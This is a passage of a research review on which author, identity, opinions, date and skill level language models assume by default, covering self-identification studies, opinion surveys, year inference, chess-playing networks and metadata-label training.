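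OLMo-3-32B shows how spread out such a default can be. It named no AI system in half of its answers. The name it gave most often was GPT, in 25.6% of answers, compared with 4.0% each for Claude and DeepSeek and 2.3% for Gemini. When asked who it worked for, it replied that it was an AI assistant there to help with questions. Saying that "OLMo-3 thinks it is ChatGPT" would therefore misdescribe its typical answer.

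The label "Assistant" already suggests that the speaker is a chatbot, so these questions mostly test which chatbot the model assumes. They provide little evidence of how often it would assume a chatbot if nothing pointed to one. To study how steering changes the speaker, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses openings such as "My job is to", which avoid this problem.

How often the model gives each name isn't simply proportional to how often that name appears in the training text. OLMo-3's pre-training text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times, a ratio of about 950 to 1, but the model named GPT only about six times as often as DeepSeek. The second ratio is rough, since 4.0% of 176 answers is only seven answers. There is no reason to expect the ratios to match, because most mentions of ChatGPT presumably come from people writing about it, and the model's answers should depend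 on how often a speaker in the text claims to be ChatGPT.

Further training on a small number of answers can change the name a model gives when asked about its identity. After training on 1,000 everyday questions with answers by Claude Sonnet 4, OLMo-3-32B named Claude in 52.8% of its answers about identity, compared with 2.8% after training on human answers to the same questions. The researchers had removed anything that mentioned an AI system or its developer from the training data, so the model must already have associated the name "Claude" with that way of writing. Models trained like this also tended to name older, better-known members of the teacher's family rather than the teacher itself (the model that wrote the answers), as you would expect if the names came from pre-training text, where the older models appear more often.

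On this account, a model infers the author from the style, then gives that author's name. Rewriting Claude's answers in the voice of a caveman removed nearly all of the effect in two of the three models tested, which supports this account.

*Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating* is evidence against the simple version of this account. Its experiments had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer questions while imitating one another, then trained three other models on the answers. As measured by a classifier that could usually tell the teachers apart, the imitations moved about 14 percentage points towards their targets on average, and the trained models' own writing moved about 11 points in the same direction. But when the trained models made claims about their identity, they named the family that had actually written the answers 18 points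 more often than after training on human answers, while claims to be the imitated model rose by a negligible 0.3 points.

Imitation may leave traces of the real writer that the models associate with a name and the classifier doesn't detect, though the experiments don't identify any. Some individual results are also puzzling. For example, training a Qwen base model on answers by GPT-4o made it name GPT 25 points less often than training on human answers did, although the earlier tests had found an increase. Most combinations had only one training run, so I would not put much weight on any single result.

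A model can also use another model's name without sharing its views. After training on Claude's answers, the largest Qwen 3.5 model gave the name Claude 40% of the time. When asked about Taiwan, it still called the island an inalienable part of China in all five samples, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 avoided taking a side. *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating* likewise warns against treating a claimed name as a belief.

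An assistant can also have the right name but fill in other details from human authors. Marks and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4.5 using the phrases "our ancestors" and "our biology" to explain why humans crave sugar. Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

### When the prompt supplies the name

Another experiment prompted DeepSeek v3.1 base with only a statement that what followed was a conversation between a human and Claude-5, GPT-5 or Grok-5. None of the three appeared in the model's training text as a released product. The experimenter sampled 50 completions for each name at temperature 1.

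Many of the completions were incoherent, and some were stories about AI or excerpts from papers rather than chats. In the coherent ones, the model usually began by completing the name, so that "Claude-5." became "Claude-5.3" or "Claude-5.1-Sonnet". It then often introduced the conversation, sometimes in the style of a press release and sometimes in the style of a casual internet user. One introduction placed a conversation with GPT-5 at an address in Boston in the summer of 2017.

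Some of the chats were ordinary questions and answers about pendulums or Windows. In others, the assistant praised a user's vague scientific theory, discussed its own consciousness or played a villain with an implausible plan. In a few, the supposedly human user was obviously a chatbot too. The experimenter picked examples by hand and didn't count the categories, so the results show the range of assistants the model can produce, but not how likely each one is.

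The assistant in a text and the author of the text can be different people. A press officer who publishes a transcript has reasons to make the assistant look good, and a novelist has reasons to make it sinister. A base model has to infer which kind of author is presenting the conversation, and this affects how the assistant behaves.

### Model generations as a natural experiment

ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and text by and about chatbots has spread across the web since then. If a base model's self-identification reflects which authors were common in its training text, it should differ between models trained before and after this change.

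On the whole, the names that models give follow the date of their training text. Pythia, which was trained on a collection from 2020, is the only tested base model that doesn't mostly name GPT, and training it on GPT-4o's answers had no significant effect on its claims. Claude's share begins to grow with the OLMo models, whose text is more recent, and training on Claude's or Gemini's answers has an effect only on the later models. It is hard to see why a fixed preference of the networks would follow the release dates of commercial products.

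But newer models differ from Pythia in much more than chatbot text. They are generally larger and more capable, and among the later models, the larger ones picked up a teacher's name more readily. A weak model might fail to name GPT because it can't keep track of the question. The labels "User" and "Assistant" also suggested a chatbot far less strongly in 2020. Nine models are too few to separate these explanations statistically.

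Some developers deliberately add data about a model's identity, which is probably why the Qwen 3.5 base models name Qwen. One open-model project has generated 896,422 short conversations, intended as a small part of a pre-training mixture, in which an assistant gives its name and developer and corrects users who take it for Gemini or GLM. A base model trained on them would probably identify itself correctly, but we would learn little from that about the chatbots on the web.

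Another confound is distillation, in which developers train a model on a different model's output. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with Claude on an industrial scale. In a survey of 190 post-trained models, when Moonshot's Kimi K2 models gave a wrong name, it was Claude at least 95% of the time, which fits the accusation. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 has sometimes claimed to be DeepSeek when asked in Chinese. Distillation seems an unlikely explanation there. A simpler one is that the Chinese chatbot text in Claude's training data often came from DeepSeek. A wrong name alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a developer deliberately copied another model or collected its output from the web.

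Distillation and added identity data both undermine the idea that a model's self-identification measures how common each chatbot is on the web. They do little to weaken the broader claim that self-identification reflects the training text, because both add text by a particular author to the training data.

A controlled experiment would change only the training text. Marks and colleagues cite one by Tice and colleagues (2026), who increased the share of pre-training text describing either well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. After post-training, the assistants behaved better or worse accordingly. A similar experiment with names, for example replacing "ChatGPT" with an invented name throughout the training text, would directly test whether base models get their self-identification from that text.

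## The opinions, background and date a model assumes

A base model rarely states its author's politics, age or date of writing, so researchers usually infer them by comparison:

1. They give the model questions without naming an author and record its answers, or the probability of each answer.
2. They collect answers to the same questions from labelled groups. These can be real people, such as Republicans in a survey, or the same model told to answer as a Republican.
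3. They calculate how similar the unlabelled answers are to each group's answers and report the closest group as the default.

The last step always produces a closest group, even if no group fits well. The closest group can also be one that wrote none of the training text. Suppose half the authors in a training set are liberals, 90% of whom support some policy, and half are conservatives, 10% of whom support it. A model that has learned this mix gives support a probability of 50%. If moderates in the survey are evenly split on the policy, they match the model perfectly, although none of the authors were moderates. A model that answered at random would match them just as well.

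Asking several questions in a row would help separate these cases. If the model imitates a mix of liberal and conservative authors, a liberal first answer should make a liberal second answer more likely. Random answers would show no such link. Most researchers who survey models ask each question separately, so they can't detect this link.

### Opinion surveys

The best-known early example is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Each prompt contained only a question and its lettered answers. They recorded the probability of each letter as the next token, left out the option to refuse, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. They then compared the results with the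 answers of 60 groups of Americans.

The similarity measure accounts for the order of the answers. The Wasserstein distance between two sets of answers is the least movement of probability needed to turn one into the other, counted as the amount moved times the number of steps. Suppose the options run from "a great deal" through "a fair amount" and "not too much" to "not at all", and every respondent chose the first. A model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" is one step away, and one that puts it all on "not at all" is three steps away. Dividing each distance by the maximum of three and subtracting the result from 1 gives similarities of 0.67 and 0. The final score is the average similarity over all questions.

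The scores for two of OpenAI's models show the general pattern:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base models' opinions were closest to those of moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that this might be because the models were all trained on similar snapshots of the internet, and so on text by similar writers. The opinions of OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. This roughly matches the backgrounds of the people OpenAI had hired to rate replies, who were mostly young and college-educated, though the data used for the released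 models was not public. The comparison also isn't a controlled test of post-training, because OpenAI built text-davinci-002, the predecessor of text-davinci-003, on a different base model from davinci.

Although text-davinci-003's answers were closest to those of liberals, they varied much less than the answers of a real group of liberals. On most questions, it gave a single answer a probability above 99%, including approval of Joe Biden. Its answers were more like the most common liberal answer repeated every time. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any model was.

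The models also did not resemble the same group on every subject. Santurkar and colleagues divided the questions into 23 topics and found that the group closest to a model overall was also the closest on 39% to 62% of topics, depending on the model. The two most recent OpenAI models tested, for example, resembled conservatives on religion. These results only weakly support the idea that each model assumed one consistent author, although real people also hold mixed views.

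### When the answer depends on the letter

The results for base models may be very weak evidence of which author a model assumes. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau, and changed the order of the answer choices. All the models leaned towards whichever answer was labelled A. GPT-2 seemed to represent a population with too many men when the answers to the question about sex were in their usual order, and reversing the order could make it seem to represent one with too many women.

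They corrected for this by averaging each model's answers over different orders of the answer choices. The base models' answers were then split almost evenly on every question, whatever the model's size. One question asks whether the respondent has given birth in the past 12 months. Any realistic mix of authors would mostly answer no, so an even split suggests that the models' choice of letter had little to do with the question. A model that always chose A would also produce an even split, because each answer is labelled A equally often.

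This gives a simpler explanation for which groups the base models resembled. In the Pew surveys, the answers of people on low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics are closest to an even split. The answers of people over 65 and widowed people are furthest from it, and Santurkar and colleagues had named both groups among those that models represented worst. They also found that shuffling the answers left their main rankings largely unchanged, but that can't rule out this explanation, because a model that answers at random resembles the same groups whatever order the answers are in.

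Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question. But even GPT-4, the model most similar to the census, was closer to it than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberals after post-training could be an artefact too. This seems less convincing, because other researchers found a similar lean to the left with different kinds of questions.

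Newer base models have the same problem. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B questions from the same Pew collection, with numbered answers. They selected sets of questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly gave opposing answers. Each model chose the first answer on 94.9% to 100% of the questions in every set.

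These percentages measure how often a model picked the same position in the list, not how often it took the same side. Liu and colleagues don't interpret them as preferences, because the base models had not been trained to answer in this format. They also recorded only the number with the highest score, so a probability of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. The percentages also don't show whether the models favored the number 1 or whichever option came first. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that a bias toward the letter A persisted when A was not the first option.

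A bias toward the first answer can easily look like a stable opinion. Suppose the first answer is the one Democrats usually give on 60 of 100 questions, the one Republicans usually give on 30, and neither on 10. A model that always picks the first answer will agree with Democrats on 60 of the 90 questions where it agrees with either party, or 67%. Repeating the test or rewording the questions won't change this result. If the Republican answer came first on 60 questions and the Democratic answer on 30, the same model would look Republican.

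Post-training can give a model real opinions, in the sense that its answers depend on their meaning. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the three base models on answers in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. On questions about party politics that the training had covered in different words, models trained on an uneven mix agreed with the more common side too much, exceeding its share of the training answers by about 12 percentage points on average. The excess remained when the researchers used the full probabilities rather than only the top answer, but it was much smaller when the models wrote out their reasoning first. On questions that the training had not covered, the models also moved towards the more common side, but usually by less.

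Searching a model's training data for political statements may not reveal the source of such opinions. Liu and colleagues next used some of the fine-tuned models as teachers, and trained smaller base models on the teachers' answers to questions about mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. The questions did not ask for opinions, but the smaller models' political, educational and religious leanings still shifted towards those of their teachers.

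### Age, race and gender

Most later studies of default demographics use post-trained models and let them reply in words, which avoids the bias towards a letter. Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, wrote 100 social situations with the help of GPT-4o. In one, an employee asks a cautious supervisor for permission to present a project to senior management. Five post-trained models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1 8B, wrote the supervisor's reply first without demographic labels and then with labels such as "Hispanic" or "immigrant" for both characters.

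Tan and Lee turned each reply into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning and measured how far each label moved it from the unlabelled reply. They reasoned that if a label hardly changed the reply, the model was probably already assuming it. By this measure, the default person was a middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, white, atheist man with centrist views.

But a label can also have little effect because it gives the model nothing to write about. "Buddhist" suggests more things a character might mention than "atheist" does. In Gemma-2 9B, "Buddhist" and "migrant worker" caused the largest changes among the labels for religion and nationality, which fits both explanations. People also rarely describe themselves as able-bodied or native-born, so a model could treat those labels as unremarkable without having assumed them.

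Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, had GPT-4o and Claude, both post-trained, rate how offensive 1,500 texts were and how polite another 3,717 were. Three people of known gender, race, age, occupation and education had already rated each text, so the researchers could compare different groups' ratings with those the models gave when the prompt described no one. Some prompts told the model to rate as a person with particular traits, such as age and gender. As a check, others gave irrelevant details, such as the person's height, zodiac sign and house number. If a house number changes the ratings as much as an age does, the effect of the age isn't good evidence about identity.

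Gender, race and age labels had notable effects, unlike in some earlier studies. This shows that the models use the labels when the prompt includes them, but not which gender or age, if any, the models assume when it doesn't.

A more direct method is to have the model fill in the missing details. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave 826 completed personality questionnaires to five models, all prompted as assistants. They asked the models to describe, for each one, a person who would answer that way, and repeated this ten times. The people GPT-4o invented were 99.0% white, 64.5% centrist and 0.1% conservative. GPT-3.5's were 88.6% white and 75.1% centrist, and none were conservative.

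The two models differed widely on gender. GPT-3.5 made 91% of its people women, while GPT-4o made 26% women, 45% men and 29% non-binary. The mix of authors on the web can't have changed that much between two models from the same company, so post-training is a more likely cause. The questionnaire answers also affected gender. When Amidei and colleagues altered them to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait in one theory of personality, 89% of GPT-4o's people were non-binary. An earlier version of GPT-4o had filled in the original questionnaires while imitating a group that was 79% women, so GPT-3.5 may have been responding to a real clue in the answers.

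These people are also invented characters rather than authors. As with the assistant in a transcript, a character's background can differ from the author's.

Which reader a model assumes is a separate question. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) examined the language models inside speech systems. Most replied in a style suited to adults when no age was given. But when the prompt described both a child's and an adult's preferences without indicating which applied, they didn't consistently favor the adult's. So an adult style doesn't by itself show that a model has assumed an adult reader.

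### The year

The date of writing is easier to study, because many questions have a different correct answer each year. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) used Wikipedia tables and GPT-4 to make 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. In a manual check of 200 questions, 92.5% were sound. They gave the test questions to the base model Llama 2 70B without a date, after five example questions whose answers don't change over time. They compared its answers with the correct ones for each year, so the years served as the labelled groups.

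Llama 2's training text ran to September 2022, but its answers fitted 2019 best and were spread widely across the years. On a scale from 0 to 100 that measures shared words, the model scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022 and 19.8 against those for 2021. It scored 55.9 when each answer was compared with the year it fitted best, so it often gave an answer that had been right at some point.

Zhao and colleagues think this happens because pre-training text contains too little about the most recent facts. A minister who took office in 2019 appears in the news from that year and in much of what people wrote over the next three years, while a successor who took over in the summer of 2022 had only a few weeks of coverage before the training text ended. A model that matches frequencies would name the earlier minister more often. This explanation is plausible, but they could not count mentions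 of each minister because they did not know exactly what text Llama 2 was trained on.

Fine-tuning changed the year the model assumed. After the model was trained on 5,000 questions with their answers for 2022, its score for 2022 rose from 17.2 to 27.9 on prompts that still gave no date. Its score for the best-fitting year barely changed, at 55.4, so fine-tuning seems to have changed which year's answer the model gave rather than how many questions it could answer. The researchers had picked training questions that Llama 2 could already sometimes answer correctly, and the test questions came from different Wikipedia pages. Training on answers from random years did not have the same effect. Putting the year and some up-to-date examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning, with a score of 27.4. Fine-tuning could also shift the model towards an earlier year, raising its score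 for 2010 to as much as 2.8 times the original.

More recent work suggests that a model can have several default dates, depending on how researchers ask. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) had base models continue openings such as "In 1960 there" for each year from 1950 to 2050. They looked for the first year in which present and future verbs were more likely than "was" or "were". Across 13 base models, that year was on average 0.85 years from the date when the model's training text ends. They also had models complete statements about the current year, such as "The year is".

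| What the researchers measured | Model | End of training text | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that change | Llama 2 70B (base) | 2022 | 2019 |
| Verb tense | OLMo 2 7B (base) | 2023 | 2024 |
| Stated year | OLMo 2 7B (base) | 2023 | 2016 |
| Stated year | OLMo 2 7B (post-trained) | 2023 | 2023 |

These results are compatible because the prompts give different evidence about the date. "The year is" gives no clue to when the text was written, but an opening such as "In 2022 there" makes a recent author much more likely, since hardly anyone wrote those words in 2015. The tense test therefore probably finds the last year that the training text describes in the past tense, whatever the most common date of writing is.

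The base model's figure of 2016 is also uncertain. It is the average of the most likely answers to ten prompts, and those answers had an average probability of only about 6%. In the pre-training text, the year that most often followed "In" was 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second, so the models' answers didn't match the most frequent year. We shouldn't expect a perfect match, because people often write about past years.

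The year implied by OLMo 2 7B's choice of tense closely follows its training text. It was 2022 after the first stage of pre-training and 2024 after the second, which used a smaller, curated collection. When van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each tense followed "In" and a year in samples of the two collections, the counts implied 2020 for the first and 2024 for the second.

Post-training changed the stated year much more. Both OLMo 2 models tested then gave 2023, the most frequent year in the fine-tuning data, on every prompt, with an average probability of 52% to 60%. But the smaller model still gave 2021, with a probability of 19%, when it was fine-tuned on data without years. Part of the change therefore seems to come from learning to answer as an assistant.

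Commercial assistants can also misstate when their training text ends. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024, but Anthropic gives January 2025, and the benchmark's test of the model's knowledge pointed to December 2024. Claude 3 Opus gave 2021, two years too early. Cohere's Command A was closer, giving June 2024 when its developer gives July 2024. Like the names in the previous section, the wrong dates may come from text about older models.

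A prompt can easily change the year a model states without changing the tense it uses. Van Adrichem and colleagues told post-trained models that it was a different year, using 351 target years. The models stated the target year 94.6% of the time, but their verbs implied it only 1.7% of the time.

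## The level of skill a model assumes

The chess website Lichess publishes its users' games along with both players' Elo ratings, which are higher for stronger players. Most web pages don't include comparable facts about their authors, such as their age or how they voted. An experimenter can train a small network on the moves alone, then use the ratings to check what the network has inferred about each player. Artificial languages give even more control, because the experimenter writes the rules that produce each text.

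### A chess model that estimates ratings

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small networks on 16 million Lichess games. Each game was a string of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", which the networks learned to predict one character at a time. Karvonen did not give them the rules of chess or the players' ratings. The larger network, with 50 million parameters in 16 layers, still made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

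Estimating a player's skill should help the network predict moves, since someone who blunders a knight on move six will probably blunder again. To test whether the network does this, Karvonen trained a linear probe on its activations between turns 25 and 35, after it had seen at least 48 moves. The first version estimated White's rating and was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the players had ratings between 1,550 and 1,900, so even a poor probe could get fairly close by guessing the middle of that range.

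A second version only had to separate players rated below 1,550 from players rated above 2,050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the untrained network. Random weights still pass on some information about the moves, so 69.3% is a better baseline than a coin toss.

These results don't measure the skill that the network assumes at move one, where a probe trained on the middle of games may not work. The second probe also leaves out typical players, because the average rating in the training games was 1,690, which falls in the gap between its two groups.

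A more direct test would be to have the network play both sides of many games at temperature 1, and then to estimate a rating for each game. If the network had learned the mix of players and could play well enough to imitate them, most of the games should look like games between players rated from 1,550 to 1,900.

### Twenty random moves

Karvonen also made a skill vector by averaging the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding this vector should make the network play like a stronger player, and subtracting it should make it play like a weaker one. The networks then played 5,000 games in each condition against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest level, rated roughly 1,300. Some games started normally and others after 20 random moves. The table gives win rates in percent, with a draw counting as half a win.

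| Network and start | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 16 layers, random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 layers, random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

In normal games, adding the vector hardly helped. Karvonen suggests this is because the average player in the training games was already stronger than the network. If so, the network was already playing about as well as it could, so imitating a better player made little difference. The small gains may also be slightly overstated, since Karvonen tried several settings and reported the best.

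When games began with random moves, the larger network's win rate fell by 53 points, and the vector restored half of that loss. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like the moves of terrible players, so the network predicts more terrible moves. To check this, Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random starts, and it classified 99.4% as low-skill.

The rival explanation is that the positions are unfamiliar. Twenty random moves lead to boards that rarely occur in human games, so the network might be unable to predict good moves there, even for a strong player. The probe result doesn't rule this out, because Karvonen trained the probe on human games with only two labels, and it may label any unfamiliar position "low".

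The vector is better evidence for the weak-player explanation. It came entirely from human games, and it helped about ten times as much after random moves as in normal games. If the only problem were that the network had never been trained on such positions, it isn't obvious why the difference between strong and weak human players would help so much. But strong players' games may differ from weak players' games in other ways, and the vector would include those differences.

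Both explanations could easily be partly right, since half of the loss remained. One way to separate them would be to start games with common beginner mistakes. Those positions would be familiar but would still suggest weak players. If the win rate fell and the vector restored it, unfamiliarity couldn't be the reason.

The evidence from code is similarly ambiguous. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), GPT-3.5 completed 45.4% of lines correctly in normal code but only 22.9% in bug-prone code. On average, the models tested produced correct and buggy completions of the bug-prone code about equally often. The models may be continuing what looks like a careless programmer's work, or bug-prone code may just be hard to write, for people and models alike.

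The proportion of bugs in the training text doesn't determine the level of skill a model assumes either. The models in *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) were trained on fewer bugs than fixes overall, yet they wrote the buggy version more often. When the researchers instead compared the lowest token probability in each version, it was usually higher in the fix. The level of skill a model appears to assume can therefore depend on whether researchers sample its code or compare its token probabilities.

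### How well a model plays and whom it imitates

A model's playing strength can misrepresent the skill it assumes, partly because strength also depends on how people sample from the model. Suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among six blunders. A model that matches these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1. With greedy decoding, it plays the best move every time, which none of the players it learned from could do.

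Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found this effect in real games. They trained chess networks without ratings, using only games by players below a certain level. At a temperature close to zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. Low temperature works like a majority vote, which removes mistakes that only some players make. The effect depends on players making different mistakes, and a network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Judging the first network's assumed player by its low-temperature games would overestimate that player by about 500 points.

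A network can also contain knowledge that doesn't show when it plays weakly. Maia-2 is a chess model that takes both players' ratings as input and predicts what people at that level would play. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when given the lowest rating but finds the best move when given a higher one. They then trained probes on its activations to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating.

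They then retrained only the network's final layer to choose the best move. Given new positions and a low rating, the model chose the best move 82.8% of the time, up from 14.4%. The share was still 80.0% when they retrained the layer using only activations from the highest rating, so the layer had not just learned to correct the low-rating activations. The information needed for the better move must therefore have been present when Maia-2 was imitating a beginner.

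The conditions for the retraining were very favorable, though. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate final layer for each concept, and used only positions that Maia-2 could already solve at its highest rating. On positions involving other concepts, these layers mostly did worse than the original. So although the experiment shows that blunders alone are poor evidence of ignorance, it didn't uncover strong all-round skill in the weak player.

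Karvonen's probe was most accurate at the network's last layer, so Karvonen guessed that the network works out possible moves first and uses its skill estimate to choose among them at the end. In the related model Maia-3, the rating seems to change how the network computes a move as well as which move it picks. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of Maia-3's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the score of a given move changed. As the rating input rose from 700 to 2,500, the heads that mattered most for attacking two pieces at once were on average 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper in the eight-layer network. A smaller shift occurred for quiet moves and even for blunders.

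### Models that receive the rating

The user supplies the player's skill to Maia-2 and Maia-3, so the models don't need to infer it. The original Maia, from *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020), was instead a set of nine networks, each trained on one band of ratings between 1,100 and 1,900. Stronger and weaker players choose different moves, so a network that always predicts the same move in a given position can't match every level.

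Allie, the model that Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) describe in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, handles all levels with one network. It has a learned vector for a very weak player, rated 500, and another for a very strong one, rated 3,000. For a player with rating k, the input is a blend of the two:

e(k) = γ × e(weak) + (1 − γ) × e(strong), where γ = (3,000 − k) / 2,500

A player rated 1,500 is therefore 60% weak and 40% strong. Each training game began with two such blends, one for each player.

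Allie doesn't really have a default skill the way Karvonen's network does. Its training games always included ratings, so leaving them out would give it a kind of input that didn't occur in training. Its developers also thinned out the training games so that each 100-point rating band had roughly the same number. Even if Allie had learned to infer a missing rating, its estimate would reflect this balancing rather than the usual mix of players on Lichess.

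Giving a model a rating doesn't guarantee that it can play at that level. In games against people on Lichess, Allie received its opponent's rating as its own. Against players rated 1,100 it performed at 1,134, but against players rated 2,500 it performed at only 2,136. It reached 2,528 only when it also searched through possible future moves. Similarly, a network that infers skill could correctly identify a grandmaster and still play badly, and its win rate would make it look as if it had assumed a weaker player.

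Allie's results also give some support to the idea that random positions are hard in themselves. Its most likely move was legal in every position tested from human games. In random games it was legal 99.9% of the time, but only 96.6% when the king was in check. The illegal moves can hardly be imitations of weak players, because Lichess doesn't let anyone make an illegal move.

### What labels do when they are missing

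A third option, besides hiding every label or always supplying one, is to train with labels and then leave them out of the test prompts. Higuchi and colleagues tested this with their 32 artificial grammars. Each string starts as one symbol, and five rounds of rules replace every symbol with two or three others. Each round uses one of two sets of rules, which gives 2⁵ = 32 grammars. A label identifies the set used in one round, so five labels identify the grammar. Half of the training strings had labels, while the other half and all the test prompts had placeholders instead. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each network completed grammatically.

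| Labels in training | 1 token | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 81 | 83 | 82 | 83 |
| One | 20 | 80 | 82 | 88 | 86 |
| Three | 0 | 7 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| Five | 0 | 0 | 74 | 83 | 82 |

Detailed labels made performance much worse when the prompt had five tokens, but the gap had largely closed by ten. Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the mixture formula into two steps. A network trained with labels first has to infer the missing label from the prompt, then infer the grammar from the label and the prompt together. Labelled strings supply the label, so they give practice only in the second step, and the network learns the first step less well. This hurts most when the prompt is short. A longer prompt makes the label easy to infer, and the network then benefits from its extra practice in the second step. They suggest that average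 loss hardly differed between the networks because these two effects roughly cancel out.

The theory fits the general pattern but not every row. Five labels make the second step trivial, so they should help most with long prompts. But the gains of two to seven points came from one or three labels, and five labels brought no clear gain.

The zeros are also hard to reconcile with the equal losses. A network that completed fewer than 1% of prompts grammatically at temperature 1 would have a loss at least 4.6 higher per string than a perfect predictor's, since −ln(0.01) is 4.6. The strings have at most 243 tokens, so that is at least about 0.02 per token. But at each position that Higuchi and colleagues report, the four networks' losses on unlabelled strings were within 0.0005 of each other.

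The test's design may explain the discrepancy. The prompts came from a pooled grammar that allows all the rules at once, so a prompt could combine rules that never occurred together in training. The one-token column also suggests that each network wrote nearly the same text every time, as it would under greedy decoding. The 20% has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what you get if one run in five scores 100% and the others score zero. The networks' full probability distributions were probably much more alike than their completions.

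For the first token of a string, where the network has only placeholders as input, the loss was 0.9224 in all four cases. As far as the loss shows, training with labels did not change the default for the first token. A clearer difference appeared as the text continued, with the label-trained networks slower to build up a readable estimate of the source.

With real language, how well a model handles unlabelled text depends mainly on whether its training included any. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, a model trained on ordinary text averaged 55.7% on ten unlabelled tests. Labelling every training document with a web address lowered the average to 50.3%. When the researchers left out the addresses for the last tenth of training, the average rose to 56.7%.

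That last model's default also seems to lie between its better and worse sources. On questions that require common sense, it scored 54.7% without a label, 53.6% with the address of the forum 4chan and 60.9% with the address of a trivia site. The unlabelled score fell between the other two on all four tests reported, as you would expect from a mix of authors. This isn't strong evidence, because the researchers chose the two sites for their contrast.

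The closest thing to a skill label for ordinary text is probably a quality score. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* trained one model with a score for educational value before 90% of its documents. Without a score in the prompt, this model averaged 45.8% on nine tests, compared with 46.7% for a model that had never seen scores. When the prompt included five worked examples, the two were almost level, at 46.6% and 46.7%. Adding "Quality Score: 5" to those prompts raised the first model's average to 47.0%. The differences are small, but they go in the direction that Higuchi and colleagues would predict. The training text contained only documents rated 3 or higher, which limited how much the top label could help.

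Training with labels can even improve how well a model represents unlabelled authors when the text is long enough. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to identify which of 13 journalists had written a Guardian article, using the model's activations after at most 100 tokens. The probes did worst on the model trained without labels and best on models trained with web addresses or detailed descriptions of topic and format. This is compatible with the result for the grammars, where 100 tokens would be a long prompt.

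So if a model has trained on enough unlabelled text, training it with labels as well has little effect on its average predictions for unlabelled text. The labels mainly make the default easier to replace with a label and, in some cases, harder to change with a short prompt. This assumes that the unlabelled documents are a fair sample of the whole. In one variant of the web-address experiment, the researchers named only the most common sites, which covered 42% of the text, and marked the rest "unknown". For a model trained that way, "unknown" indicates a less common site, so a prompt with that label would produce a different default from a prompt with no label.

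Developers now train large models with labels too. The report on *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes placing a readable label before each training document that gives the document's content type, language, domain and source. For part of pre-training, the model learned to predict the label as well as the text. At that stage, you could measure which kinds of document it expected by default from the probability it gave to "Code", "Book", "Paper" or "Web" before it had seen anything else.

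## Reading the default from a model's activations

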